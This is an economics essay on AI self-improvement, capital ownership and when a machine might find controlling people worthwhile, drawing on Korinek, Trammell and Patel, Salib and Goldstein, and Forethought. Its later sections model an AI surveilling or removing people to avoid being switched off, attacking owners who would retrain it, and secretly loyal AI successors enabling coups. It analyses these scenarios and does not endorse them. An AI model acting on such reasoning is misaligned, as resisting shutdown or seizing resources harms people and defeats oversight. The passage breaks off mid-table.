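Economists usually treat a machine as *capital*, which means anything productive other than labour, such as a bakery's oven. The bakery's owner, not the oven, decides whether to buy another oven, and buys one only if the extra bread will eventually pay for something the owner wants. On this view, self-improvement is a form of saving, like that of Ramsey's family, and it ends up serving people because the savers are people who want to consume later.

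### Why investment would return to people

Customers supply much of the money for improvement. A bakery that sells no bread can buy a second oven only if somebody lends it the money, and lenders do so because they expect it to sell bread later. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study from a research institute that tracks the industry, the largest AI developers plan to build infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits. Like the bakery's lenders, investors are funding these developers because they expect customers to come later.

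That can't continue for long without the customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts spending on AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once the leading developers use most of those chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require total spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

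Falling returns to improvement would also shift effort back to serving people, as they did in the model. A second oven helps a baker less than the first did, and the same is often true of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks how much faster new improvements arrive when a technology is already 1 per cent better. If they arrive more than 1 per cent faster, progress speeds up by itself. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the figure is well below 1 per cent, so steady progress has needed more and more research effort.

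Revenue can postpone the fall by paying for the chips and data whose shortage holds research back. A company that starts serving people early may therefore also keep improving for longer.

### Broad automation against research

Owners who want a return must also choose what their machines will do. In the 2025 Epoch AI essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that ordinary work would pay better than research.

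They began with American labour productivity, which grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research accounted for about 0.2 points of this, and they estimated that public research added as much again, so research produced about a fifth of the growth. Roughly half came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The economy also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a machine that can do most jobs has a far larger market outside the laboratory. And a company that does research keeps only a small part of the benefit.

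One reply is that AI research is special because it produces better AI researchers. Erdil and Barnett answered that researchers need experiments, and experiments need chips. If thinking and experiments can replace each other only as well as labour and machinery do in American manufacturing, a feedback loop in software alone would die out before making software ten times as efficient. They admitted that nobody had a good estimate of how well thinking can replace experiments in AI research itself.

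They also doubted that machines would master research before ordinary jobs. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's work needed nothing beyond abstract reasoning. This is a good point about medicine but a weaker one about AI research, which involves much less laboratory work. By September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues saw signs that AI systems were already speeding up AI research. The argument about lost benefits also seems weaker for AI research, because a developer that keeps a better training method secret can use it in every model it sells.

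Even if ordinary work pays better, it doesn't necessarily serve people. A machine may dig ore for a factory that makes more digging machines, and people may get nothing from it for a long time. Whether they ever benefit depends partly on what the owners want.

### Who owns the machines

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that full automation would remove the usual reason that returns on capital fall as it accumulates. While production needs people, adding capital lowers its return and raises wages, because someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Robots that can pick up the hammers would stay useful as they multiply, so the return need not fall, and nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of capital.

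This is a serious problem for the argument from falling returns, because falling returns limit self-improvement least when machines are most capable. Returns might stay high until natural resources ran short. Until then, an owner waiting for returns to fall could always gain by waiting a little longer, like the machine with a constant return.

Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. The American figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares.

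Differences in saving would widen the gap, much as in the competition Land described, except that the competitors are owners instead of machines. People who save to consume later eventually do so, and their incomes keep rising. But most of the capital ends up with people who hardly consume, so more and more machine effort goes into making machines. Trammell and Patel expected the future to belong to people who start rich, save nearly everything, take the right amount of risk and can bind their heirs to do the same.

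### One per cent of a doubling economy

Very unequal ownership could still leave everyone rich. Suppose output starts at 100 and doubles every year, and people receive only 1 per cent of it. They get 1 at the start and 128 after seven years, which is more than the whole economy originally produced.

The result depends more on the growth rate than on the share:

| Yearly growth | People's income passes the starting output, with 1 per cent | The same, with 10 per cent |
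|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | Year 7 | Year 4 |
| 20 per cent | Year 26 | Year 13 |
| 10 per cent | Year 49 | Year 25 |
| 3 per cent | Year 156 | Year 78 |

Even in the fastest case, people who used to share most of 100 could not live on 2. They would need a guaranteed minimum for the first few years.

The example also assumes that the 1 per cent is secure. If people had a 5 per cent chance each year of losing all of it, they would have about a 30 per cent chance of losing it within seven years. Gradual erosion would do less harm. If their share shrank by a tenth every year, their income would still pass the starting output in the eighth year.

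A right to 1 per cent of output is also better than ownership of 1 per cent of the machines, because the right grows with the economy whatever its holders do. Owners who spend all their income keep the same number of machines, so their income stays at 1 unit a year. If they reinvest half, their spending passes the whole economy's starting output in the fourteenth year, but by then they own less than 0.02 per cent of the machines.

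Prices may matter even more, because machines use land and energy too. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at about 5 per cent. At that level, people with 1 per cent of all income could in principle rent a fifth of the world's natural resources, if they bought nothing else. But they expected the resource share to approach 100 per cent, perhaps after a long time, as solar panels and robot factories filled the world. People with 1 per cent of income could then rent only a hundredth of the resources.

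People would have plenty of anything machines could make more of, but they might go hungry if their food needed more than a hundredth of the world's land and energy. Anyone who owned farmland would be much safer, since they could grow food on it or collect the higher rent.

### An economy without human buyers

A machine that buys electricity and spare parts is a source of demand, just like a person who buys groceries. For this reason, the economist Anton Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, called it a fallacy that firms' need for customers prevents machines from leaving people behind.

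His model treats people and machines alike. Both supply labour, and both absorb resources to maintain, improve and multiply themselves. Each population grows when its members absorb more than they need for upkeep and shrinks when they absorb less. In the simplest version, output is

Y = T^α · (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1 − α)

where *T* is something in fixed supply, such as land. *L* is the number of people (h) or machines (m), and *A* is how much work each one does. If *s* is the upkeep of each, people who own everything can support a larger population by having machines when

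(1 − α) · Aₘ/sₘ > Aₕ/sₕ

If α is 0.2 and a machine does as much work as a person for half the upkeep, the left side is 1.6 times the right, so the machines are worth having. They receive only their upkeep, and people receive their own wages and all the rent. If the machines owned everything instead, the same technology would support as many machines as possible and no people.

Korinek found that as machines became more productive, human wages and population would fall towards zero unless people kept all the property, the land and energy needed for human goods were useless to machines, or machines needed something that only human labour could produce. A secure 1 per cent of output for people is a weak form of the first condition, and a share of the land would be a stronger one.

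Korinek's slides from later that year, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), list ways machines could gain command over resources. They might legally start with some property, accumulate more by being more productive or more patient, outwit people, or use force. None of this requires consciousness, and a computer virus already takes over resources without it.

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a Slate Star Codex post partly inspired by Land, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined people bringing about such an economy themselves. The post begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. To raise profits, the company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program. An automated fund buys the shares. Eventually, the company makes batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms.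 Each change is profitable, but the economy ends up growing without making anything that a person wants.

Alexander reduced the idea to two firms. One makes mining robots and trades them for steel, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel and trades it for more robots. They could continue until they filled the universe with both.

He then raised an objection to his own story. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to companies that did, so every chain of sales should end with a person. A rich person could pay for a closed loop of companies that sold only to each other, but would have little reason to. The first companies also had human investors, who should remain "the stockholders of last resort" however many companies own one another. But he thought a loop might still form by accident, or a long chain of firms might drift away from what people want if each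 served the next slightly badly.

### Whether people could own everything and receive nothing

Arithmetic supports Alexander on the ownership of profits. Suppose two firms each earn 100 and each owns 90 per cent of the other, while people own the remaining 10 per cent of both. If the firms pay out all they receive, each pays 1,000 in dividends, made up of its own 100 and 900 from the other firm. Each sends 900 of that to the other firm and 100 to people. People therefore receive all the profits, although they own only a tenth of the shares.

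But they also have only a tenth of the votes. The managers, whether human or machine, could stop the dividends and reinvest everything. Korinek similarly saw large technology companies as forerunners of his artificial agents, because the companies absorb growing resources while their shareholders have very little control.

The comparison seems too strong for today's firms. The Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an account of his work, cites as an example the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. But companies buy servers largely to sell services and advertising, so this spending looks more like the bakery's second oven than an economy without people.

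Shareholders who get no dividends can still sell their shares and spend the money. They can't all do this at once, because together they can consume only what the machines make for people. But if many tried, the price of consumer goods would rise, which would give any firm free to make them a reason to do so. A closed loop is therefore hard to maintain while people own the firms, want more goods and can make the managers act on their wishes.

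The owners might not want more goods. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, considered an economy in which a few people own the AI industry, already consume nearly all they want and reinvest almost everything else. That economy would run much as if the machines owned it, even though every machine did as it was told. In a shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), they called an AI system that operates as an independent firm hypothetical but not implausible. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI output, left out the stage at which machines absorb much of what they produce, on the grounds that only the most extreme forecasts include it.

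Trusts could have a similar effect. Trammell and Patel noted that families can already leave wealth to descendants without letting them spend it quickly, and expected such arrangements to become more common. American foundations must spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, but this would hardly slow a foundation whose capital earned many times that. Funds that spend the least would tend to outgrow the rest. People could eventually be the legal beneficiaries of most of the world's machines but get very little use out of them.

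Korinek and Lockwood calculated how much people should take from such an economy if they could choose. In their model, a machine owns all the capital, and people live on the share of it that they collect each year. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same to people, the best share equals their discount rate, about 4 per cent, however fast the capital grows. If extra consumption loses its value more quickly, faster growth justifies taking more. In one such case, the best share is 11 per cent when the capital would otherwise grow by 20 per cent a year and, by the same formula, about 31 per cent when it would otherwise double.

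So patient people who cared about the future would still want a good deal of service from the first year. Owners could get it by demanding dividends. People without shares or wages would have to rely on the owners' generosity or on taxes, which they could impose only while they had enough political influence.

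## When controlling people would repay the effort

Taxes and dividends reach people only as long as the owners of the machines, or the machines themselves, tolerate paying them. Either might prefer to use some machine effort to control people. People can work, they hold land and energy that machines could use, and they can get in the way. Each of these reasons for control has its own break-even point, but in every case control competes with improvement. If the return on improvement is *r*, a unit of effort spent on improvement for a year adds *r* units of lasting capability, so control makes sense only if the same effort would gain more there.

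### People as workers

Suppose it takes a year's work by *K* units of machine effort to subdue a group of people. Their work then replaces *w* units of machine effort every year, and keeping and guarding them uses up *c*. Forced labour beats improvement only if

w − c > r·K

If *w* is 100, *c* is 60 and *K* is 50, the workers bring in a surplus of 40 units a year. Controlling them is worthwhile if *r* is below 0.8. A machine with a return of 1 should leave them alone, even though they would bring in a surplus.

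Keeping people would cost more than their energy use suggests. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, and that much electricity might cost 25 cents, but food is a more expensive form of energy. A field stores perhaps 1 per cent of its sunlight as food, while a solar panel turns about a fifth into electricity, so a machine could get far more power from the same land. People also need housing and sleep, and they would have to be guarded if they wanted to leave.

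The alternative is to build machines for the same work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation, cites Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production might bring below $1. Suppose that food and housing cost $24 a day, that a captive works 12 hours a day, that one robot guards ten captives around the clock, and that a robot does as much in an hour as a person. The costs per hour of work are then:

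| Running cost of a robot | Using a captive | Using a robot |
|---|---|---|
| $18 | $5.60 | $18 |
| $5 | $3.00 | $5 |
| $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| $1 | $2.20 | $1 |

Cheaper robots also make captives cheaper to guard, but captives would still lose their advantage over robots because they have to eat. If the price of robots fell by a quarter every year, this would take about seven years, and the captives' work would have to justify all the effort of subduing them within that time.

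Even the top row overstates the value of forced labour. Forethought adds that robots need much more technical progress before they can match people at every task, and until then they would presumably make poor guards too. A machine that could overpower and watch millions of people could probably also build robots to do their jobs. Forced labour might therefore be worth the effort only for a short time, or never.

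It could also last longer than this suggests. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that machines may need people for quite some time. (Salib is the law professor who expects machines to hold back from improving themselves, and Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong.) People are still better at handling awkward objects such as laundry, and they may remain better than robots at delicate work. Training data for some jobs may be hard to get, and AI systems still fail unexpectedly at tasks that look easy. Salib and Goldstein don't expect these advantages to last forever.

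Their longer-term argument relies on *comparative advantage*, the ability to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

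A machine whose goal was to find prime numbers might hire people to look after its servers for the same reason, if it was short of chips. People don't need chips to live, and their work would free chips that would otherwise control robots. If the machine was short of energy instead, the people would use up energy it needed. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark".

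Comparative advantage explains why a machine would want people's work, but not why it would pay them rather than force them, since a slave owner can benefit from comparative advantage too. A shortage of chips gives the machine some reason to pay, because robot guards need chips and wages in food or medicine don't. A technician's work must also free up chips that are worth more to the machine than what it takes to support the technician, and the theory doesn't guarantee this.

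### People as owners

A stronger party can also take what people have without wanting anything further from them. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy that works this way, for comparison with the usual model of voluntary trade. Everyone has a known rank in strength, and a stronger person can take whatever a weaker one has. The economy reaches equilibrium when nobody can take anything else they want from someone weaker.

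With five people and five houses, the strongest takes her favourite, the next strongest chooses from the remaining four, and so on until the weakest gets the one that is left. The result is efficient in the economist's sense, because any other arrangement would make somebody worse off, but that is a low standard. Labour can also be one of the goods, and Rubinstein remarked that the long history of slavery shows that this is not a special case. In a later book chapter with the same title, Richter and Rubinstein (2024) distinguish using power to seize assets from using it to force people to act against their will.

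In Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle model, the weak keep something only because each person can consume only so much. They admitted that without this limit the strongest would get everything. When Gans added a paperclip-making machine to the jungle, he gave it no such limit, so only its technology limits what it takes. If it can make paperclips only from steel, it has no use for soil, and people keep their farms. If it then learns to make them from soil, it takes the farms too. In this model, improvement is therefore dangerous to people even when the machine gets no stronger, because each new method gives it more things worth taking.

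Using power takes no resources in the original jungle model, but Gans's machine has to use resources to become stronger. It should keep getting stronger as long as the next person's holdings are worth more than the resources needed to take them. Suppose people hold 100 units of resources in total, spread evenly, and gaining enough strength to rob the weakest share *y* of them uses 80·y² units. Robbing a few more people then brings in more than it uses as long as 100 is greater than 160·y, so the machine stops after robbing the weakest 62.5 per cent. If gaining strength took half as many resources, the machine would rob everyone.

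The machine might gain more by spending those units on improving itself. If each unit spent that way would bring in 1.5, the condition becomes 100 > 1.5 × 160·y, and the machine stops at 42 per cent of people, or 83 per cent once the number of units needed halves. A good return on improvement therefore protects some people for a while. But improvement may also reduce the units needed to build strength, in which case the machine has only delayed robbing them.

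The machine must also take each step using only the resources it has already taken. Gans's machine starts with nothing, so its first step must require no resources, and he noted that philosophers usually imagine persuasion or trade at this point. Later steps might take fewer resources than a history of wars would suggest. Rubinstein pointed out that when both sides know who is stronger, the stronger can persuade the weaker to hand things over without a fight. On the other hand, the jungle model excludes alliances, which are the obvious defence for eight billion people who are each weaker than a machine.

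### People as a danger

Even people with nothing worth taking might switch a machine off. Suppose the yearly risk of this is *d*, and the machine can remove it by spending a share *y* of its effort on watching people. If it puts everything into improvement, its expected capability grows at a rate of r − d. If it watches people, it grows at r·(1 − y) with no such risk. Watching them is worthwhile if

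y < d/r

With a risk of 5 per cent a year and a return of 0.5, controlling people is worth up to a tenth of the machine's effort. With a return of 1, it is worth only a twentieth, because the same effort would achieve more elsewhere. If watching people only halves the risk, both figures halve. A machine that cared about more than the average outcome would put more effort into safety. It might also find that the easiest protection is to improve itself until people can no longer switch it off.

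Watching people uses effort every year, whereas getting rid of them uses it once. If ruling them costs *h* units a year, their work is worth *n*, and removing them would take *K*, removal is the cheaper course when

r·K < h − n

At a return of 0.5, a machine would do better to remove a population whose work is worthless than to rule it, if removal takes less effort than two years of ruling. The machine might be able to do this without killing anyone, by cutting people off from networks and weapons or by moving its equipment out of their reach. But under the formula, it has no reason to choose these gentler methods unless they take less effort.

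People are safe from this calculation while their work is worth more than the effort of ruling them. As machines take over the work, *n* falls, and a machine loses its reason to force people to work and one of its reasons to keep them alive. *K* then matters much more. An attempt to remove people could fail or wreck the things the machine wanted. Salib and Goldstein mention that people might raise *K* by building a system that destroyed valuable resources after a machine takeover, much as Russia's "Dead Hand" could launch nuclear weapons after the country's leaders were dead.

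### Trade instead of force

The danger runs both ways, and Salib and Goldstein think present law makes it worse. An AI system is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80, the owner will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts will side with the owner. A capable system can foresee this. They treat both shutdown and a machine rebellion as attacks, and use invented payoffs to show the result:

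| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects to lose everything. A treaty wouldn't help either, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

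Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If each side gains 3 from every deal, after 1,667 deals each has more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. The AI would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties would begin to deter it.

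Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and suggest that it would only raise the number of deals required. That holds only if discounting is slight. If each deal counts for a fraction *δ* less than the one before, the total cannot exceed 3/*δ*, so trade is the better choice only if *δ* is below 0.06 per cent. This limit allows discounting of about 20 per cent a year if there is a deal every day, but less than 1 per cent if there is one a month. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of deals, which would make the condition easy to meet, but people would also have to go on having something to sell. Trade in resources alone ends once each resource belongs to whoever values it most.

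Even when trade benefits both sides, each must trust the other to prefer it. The new game is another stag hunt, so a player who expects an attack should still attack first. Salib and Goldstein see law as a way to settle what each side expects. They cite evidence that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and that Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they come from people dealing with other people. Salib and Goldstein also give a less comforting example, the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich Jewish merchants for their wealth even though this drove away trade that the whole country needed.

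The proposal covers only machines of moderate power, for which an all-out fight would be a real risk. It excludes a right to self-improvement because a machine that suddenly became much stronger could change all the payoffs, and people who expected this would have little reason to honour its other rights. Salib and Goldstein would also deny machines the right to copy themselves without oversight or to hide what they can do. Peace through trade therefore depends on someone being able to restrain machines' self-improvement.

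### Rule by a few people

A paperclip maker has no reason to control people who are neither useful nor dangerous, but a dictator may. Someone who wants to be obeyed or admired, or to make a nation follow a creed, needs people to rule, and will put effort into controlling them even if their labour is worthless.

A fall in the price of running robots would make captives useless as workers, but also much cheaper to govern. Suppose a ruler posts one robot for every hundred people in a country of ten million. Running the robots day and night would cost nearly $16 billion a year at $18 an hour per robot, but less than $0.9 billion at $1.

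The loyalty of AI systems may matter more to a ruler than any financial gain. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can refuse to sign orders, and workers can strike. AI systems that obeyed one person could replace all of them, which would make strikes and disobedience much less effective. The ruler could eventually replace the supporters who helped in the takeover, too.

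This loyalty could be open, as when a head of state insists during a crisis that military robots follow his orders, and nobody settles what they should do if an order is illegal. It could also be secret. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any lawful instruction. The chief executive tells it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to the next, until these systems run the army's weapons. Solving the successor problem would make this worse, because it would preserve the wrong loyalty. A few people could also keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into the army's robots. They might not need to control much of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

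All of this assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025, and the first two routes also require governments or armies to rely on it. The report recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, preventing any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup, checking models for hidden loyalties, and making companies disclose how they use their compute. A leader trying to seize power might cancel some of these safeguards, so they have to be in place early and controlled by more than one party.

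The leader would also be taking a risk. Forethought warns that systems with hidden goals of their own might help a coup succeed and later seize power themselves. By then the leader might have no human soldiers left to send against them.

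## What improvement returns today and how companies divide their machines

The break-even points for controlling people, the switching point, and a pure improver's lead over a rival all depend on the return on improvement. The examples so far have used returns chosen for convenience, mostly between 0.1 and 1. Economists have begun to estimate actual returns, and in October 2026 Anthropic published accounts that show roughly how it divides its compute between research and customers.

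### Three elasticities

Researchers often measure progress in AI software by *algorithmic efficiency*. If they can train a model to a given standard with a third of the compute it used to take, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues start from an estimate that efficiency triples about once a year. In the ten-year plan, that rate would be a return of about 1.1, which would leave only the last eleven months for service.

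A fixed set of machines and people would probably have achieved much less, because the leading developers' staff and chips also roughly tripled every year. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no such growth, in terms of *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent, and progress accelerates if the product of these three is greater than 1:

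- the return to research, which is how much efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent
- the response of research effort to capability, which is how much more research a company gets done when its models become 1 per cent more capable
- the response of capability to efficiency, which is how much more capable the models become when efficiency rises by 1 per cent

The product measures how much of an improvement comes back after one trip around a loop. A more capable model adds to research, research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces a more capable model. If a gain of 1 per cent comes back as 1.2 per cent, progress speeds up. If it comes back as 0.8 per cent, progress slows down, although it may still be fast for some time.

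Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into the condition by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall score for AI models. They take the return to research to be about 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They also assume that a gain in software efficiency helps a model as much as an equal percentage gain in training compute. Past models gained about 4.5 points on the index whenever training compute doubled, so gaining one point requires roughly 15 per cent more efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

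Nobody has measured that last effect directly, and the nearest evidence comes from reports by Anthropic's engineers. When the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, together with its coding tool Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

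The true average for that period is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point. Research also needs chips. One estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of training large models. If that share holds for research as a whole, even a real fourfold gain in engineers' productivity would add only about 3 per cent a point to total research effort.

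But the average gain over 16 points may be a poor estimate of the gain from the latest one. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of them would have added about 17 per cent, enough to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold of 15 per cent is uncertain too, because estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ so much. They list several, and their formula gives a different threshold for each:

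| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.4 | 42 per cent |
| 2.5 times (the largest models) | 0.8 | 18 per cent |
| 3 times | 1 | 15 per cent |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

The highest estimate covers the whole process of making a model, while the others in the table cover only the first stage of training. If the highest is right, 9 per cent a point would already be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency is not, the return to research has fallen and the threshold has risen.

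### Faster research without better service

The model of the ten-year plan measures capability as the service a machine could deliver, so any improvement makes the machine more useful to people. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption. They distinguish *narrow* capability, which helps with AI research, from *broad* capability, which helps with everything else people pay for, and only narrow capability feeds back into further AI improvement.

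Suppose a 10 per cent gain in efficiency at first raises both narrow and broad capability by 10 per cent. Later, the same gain still raises narrow capability by 10 per cent but raises broad capability by only 1 per cent. The loop can then keep speeding up while customers notice little improvement. Service speeds up too only if the effect of efficiency gains on broad capability doesn't shrink too quickly.

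They might lose it because some work is much easier to check than other work. A machine can test within minutes whether a new piece of training code runs faster, and learn from the result. It may take years to find out whether a plan for an elderly patient's care was good, and there may be few records of such plans to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably extend to mathematics, games and much of software, so it would still be of some use to everyone else. A narrow system might also discover a way for models to learn from very few examples as they work, which could quickly make them better at other work.

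So far, businesses report little benefit from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. This may understate AI's benefit to people, since online experiments suggest that chatbots are worth much more to their users than the companies earn from them. Free help with a tax form, for example, hardly appears in anyone's accounts.

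A gap between narrow and broad capability would change when an owner should switch from improving a machine to using it. An owner who wants service should count only growth in broad capability as the return, and stop improving the machine when that return is too low. An owner who watches only the machine's research skill could continue long after that point, with measurements that look excellent every year. A machine that judged its own progress this way could make the same mistake.

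Even the research loop may speed up only for a while. Suppose that training a model involves two kinds of calculation, each using half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55, but making it a thousand times as efficient still leaves the total just over 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which ends unless AI learns to improve the other half too. Some calculations are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast.

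### Whether scarce chips stop the loop

Erdil and Barnett had no good estimate of how far thinking can replace experiments in AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this. A very good researcher might learn as much from one well-chosen small experiment as a mediocre one learns from ten. A shortage of chips need not stop the loop if better thinking can always save compute in this way. Otherwise, extra machine researchers will eventually have to wait for chips.

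Whitfill and Wu show that in the second case, software could improve explosively only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would have caused an explosion by themselves. They find this fairly implausible, so the chance of an explosion depends heavily on whether thinking can replace experiments.

One study estimated how easily AI companies can substitute compute for researchers by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to price changes between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that responds by using far more compute per employee can presumably replace one with the other fairly easily. In the study's first model, compute per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of compute. By that estimate, the two are good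 substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop the self-improvement loop.

Their second model accounts for the growing size of AI models. Researchers may learn little from an experiment on a small model about one a thousand times as large, so they need larger experiments as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many experiments at the full size of the latest model a company could afford. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than pay, even though each calculation had become cheaper. The new estimate was −0.1. In theory the number can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace large experiments at all.

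Both results rest on only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training of models it released, though the two sources may define training differently. An error that stayed the same every year would not affect either result, but a change in the real ratio over time would.

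So the question is still open, and with it how soon a shortage of chips would bring an owner to the switching point.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, leaves out experiments and looks more closely at the thinking involved in research. Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

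Tadepalli uses *capability* to mean the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* to mean how much of that work it gets from each unit of compute. Neither can make up for a lack of the other. If machines can do half the tasks, research could rise only about sixfold by his formula, even with unlimited compute, because people would still have to do the other half. If machines can do almost every task, but the company has only enough chips to match the work of its 1,000 human researchers, research can at most double.

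In his model, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles both efficiency and the amount of research that would be possible with unlimited compute. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its yearly growth by the growth in research staff and gets 1.07, where anything above 1 is enough. At that rate, doubling research effort makes the machines about 2.1 times as efficient.

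Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own work on models into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. After allowing for the progress that came from extra compute, he gets 3.45, far above 1.

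Both numbers are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. The loop sustained itself in 49 per cent of them. He stresses that this figure is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

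This result can be reconciled with Cunningham and colleagues' 9 per cent because the two calculations address different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the latest models already add enough to research, while Tadepalli asks whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if automation continued at its recent rate. The latest models may not yet add enough, even if the loop might eventually sustain itself. A plausible change in the rate of efficiency progress could reverse either result. Tadepalli also combines measurements from different periods, and his main estimate of efficiency comes from a small set of models over about a year and a half. A shortage of chips for experiments could also stop the loop even if both his conditions hold.

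### How Anthropic divides its compute

Companies have to decide how much to spend on improvement without waiting for economists to agree. On 26 October 2026, the company behind Claude filed Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company's spending on compute and infrastructure divided as follows:

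| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Source of the amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filing |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (at most 44 per cent) | $2.38 billion (at most 27 per cent) | Filing |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.12 billion (5 per cent) | At most $0.64 billion (7 per cent) | Press estimate |
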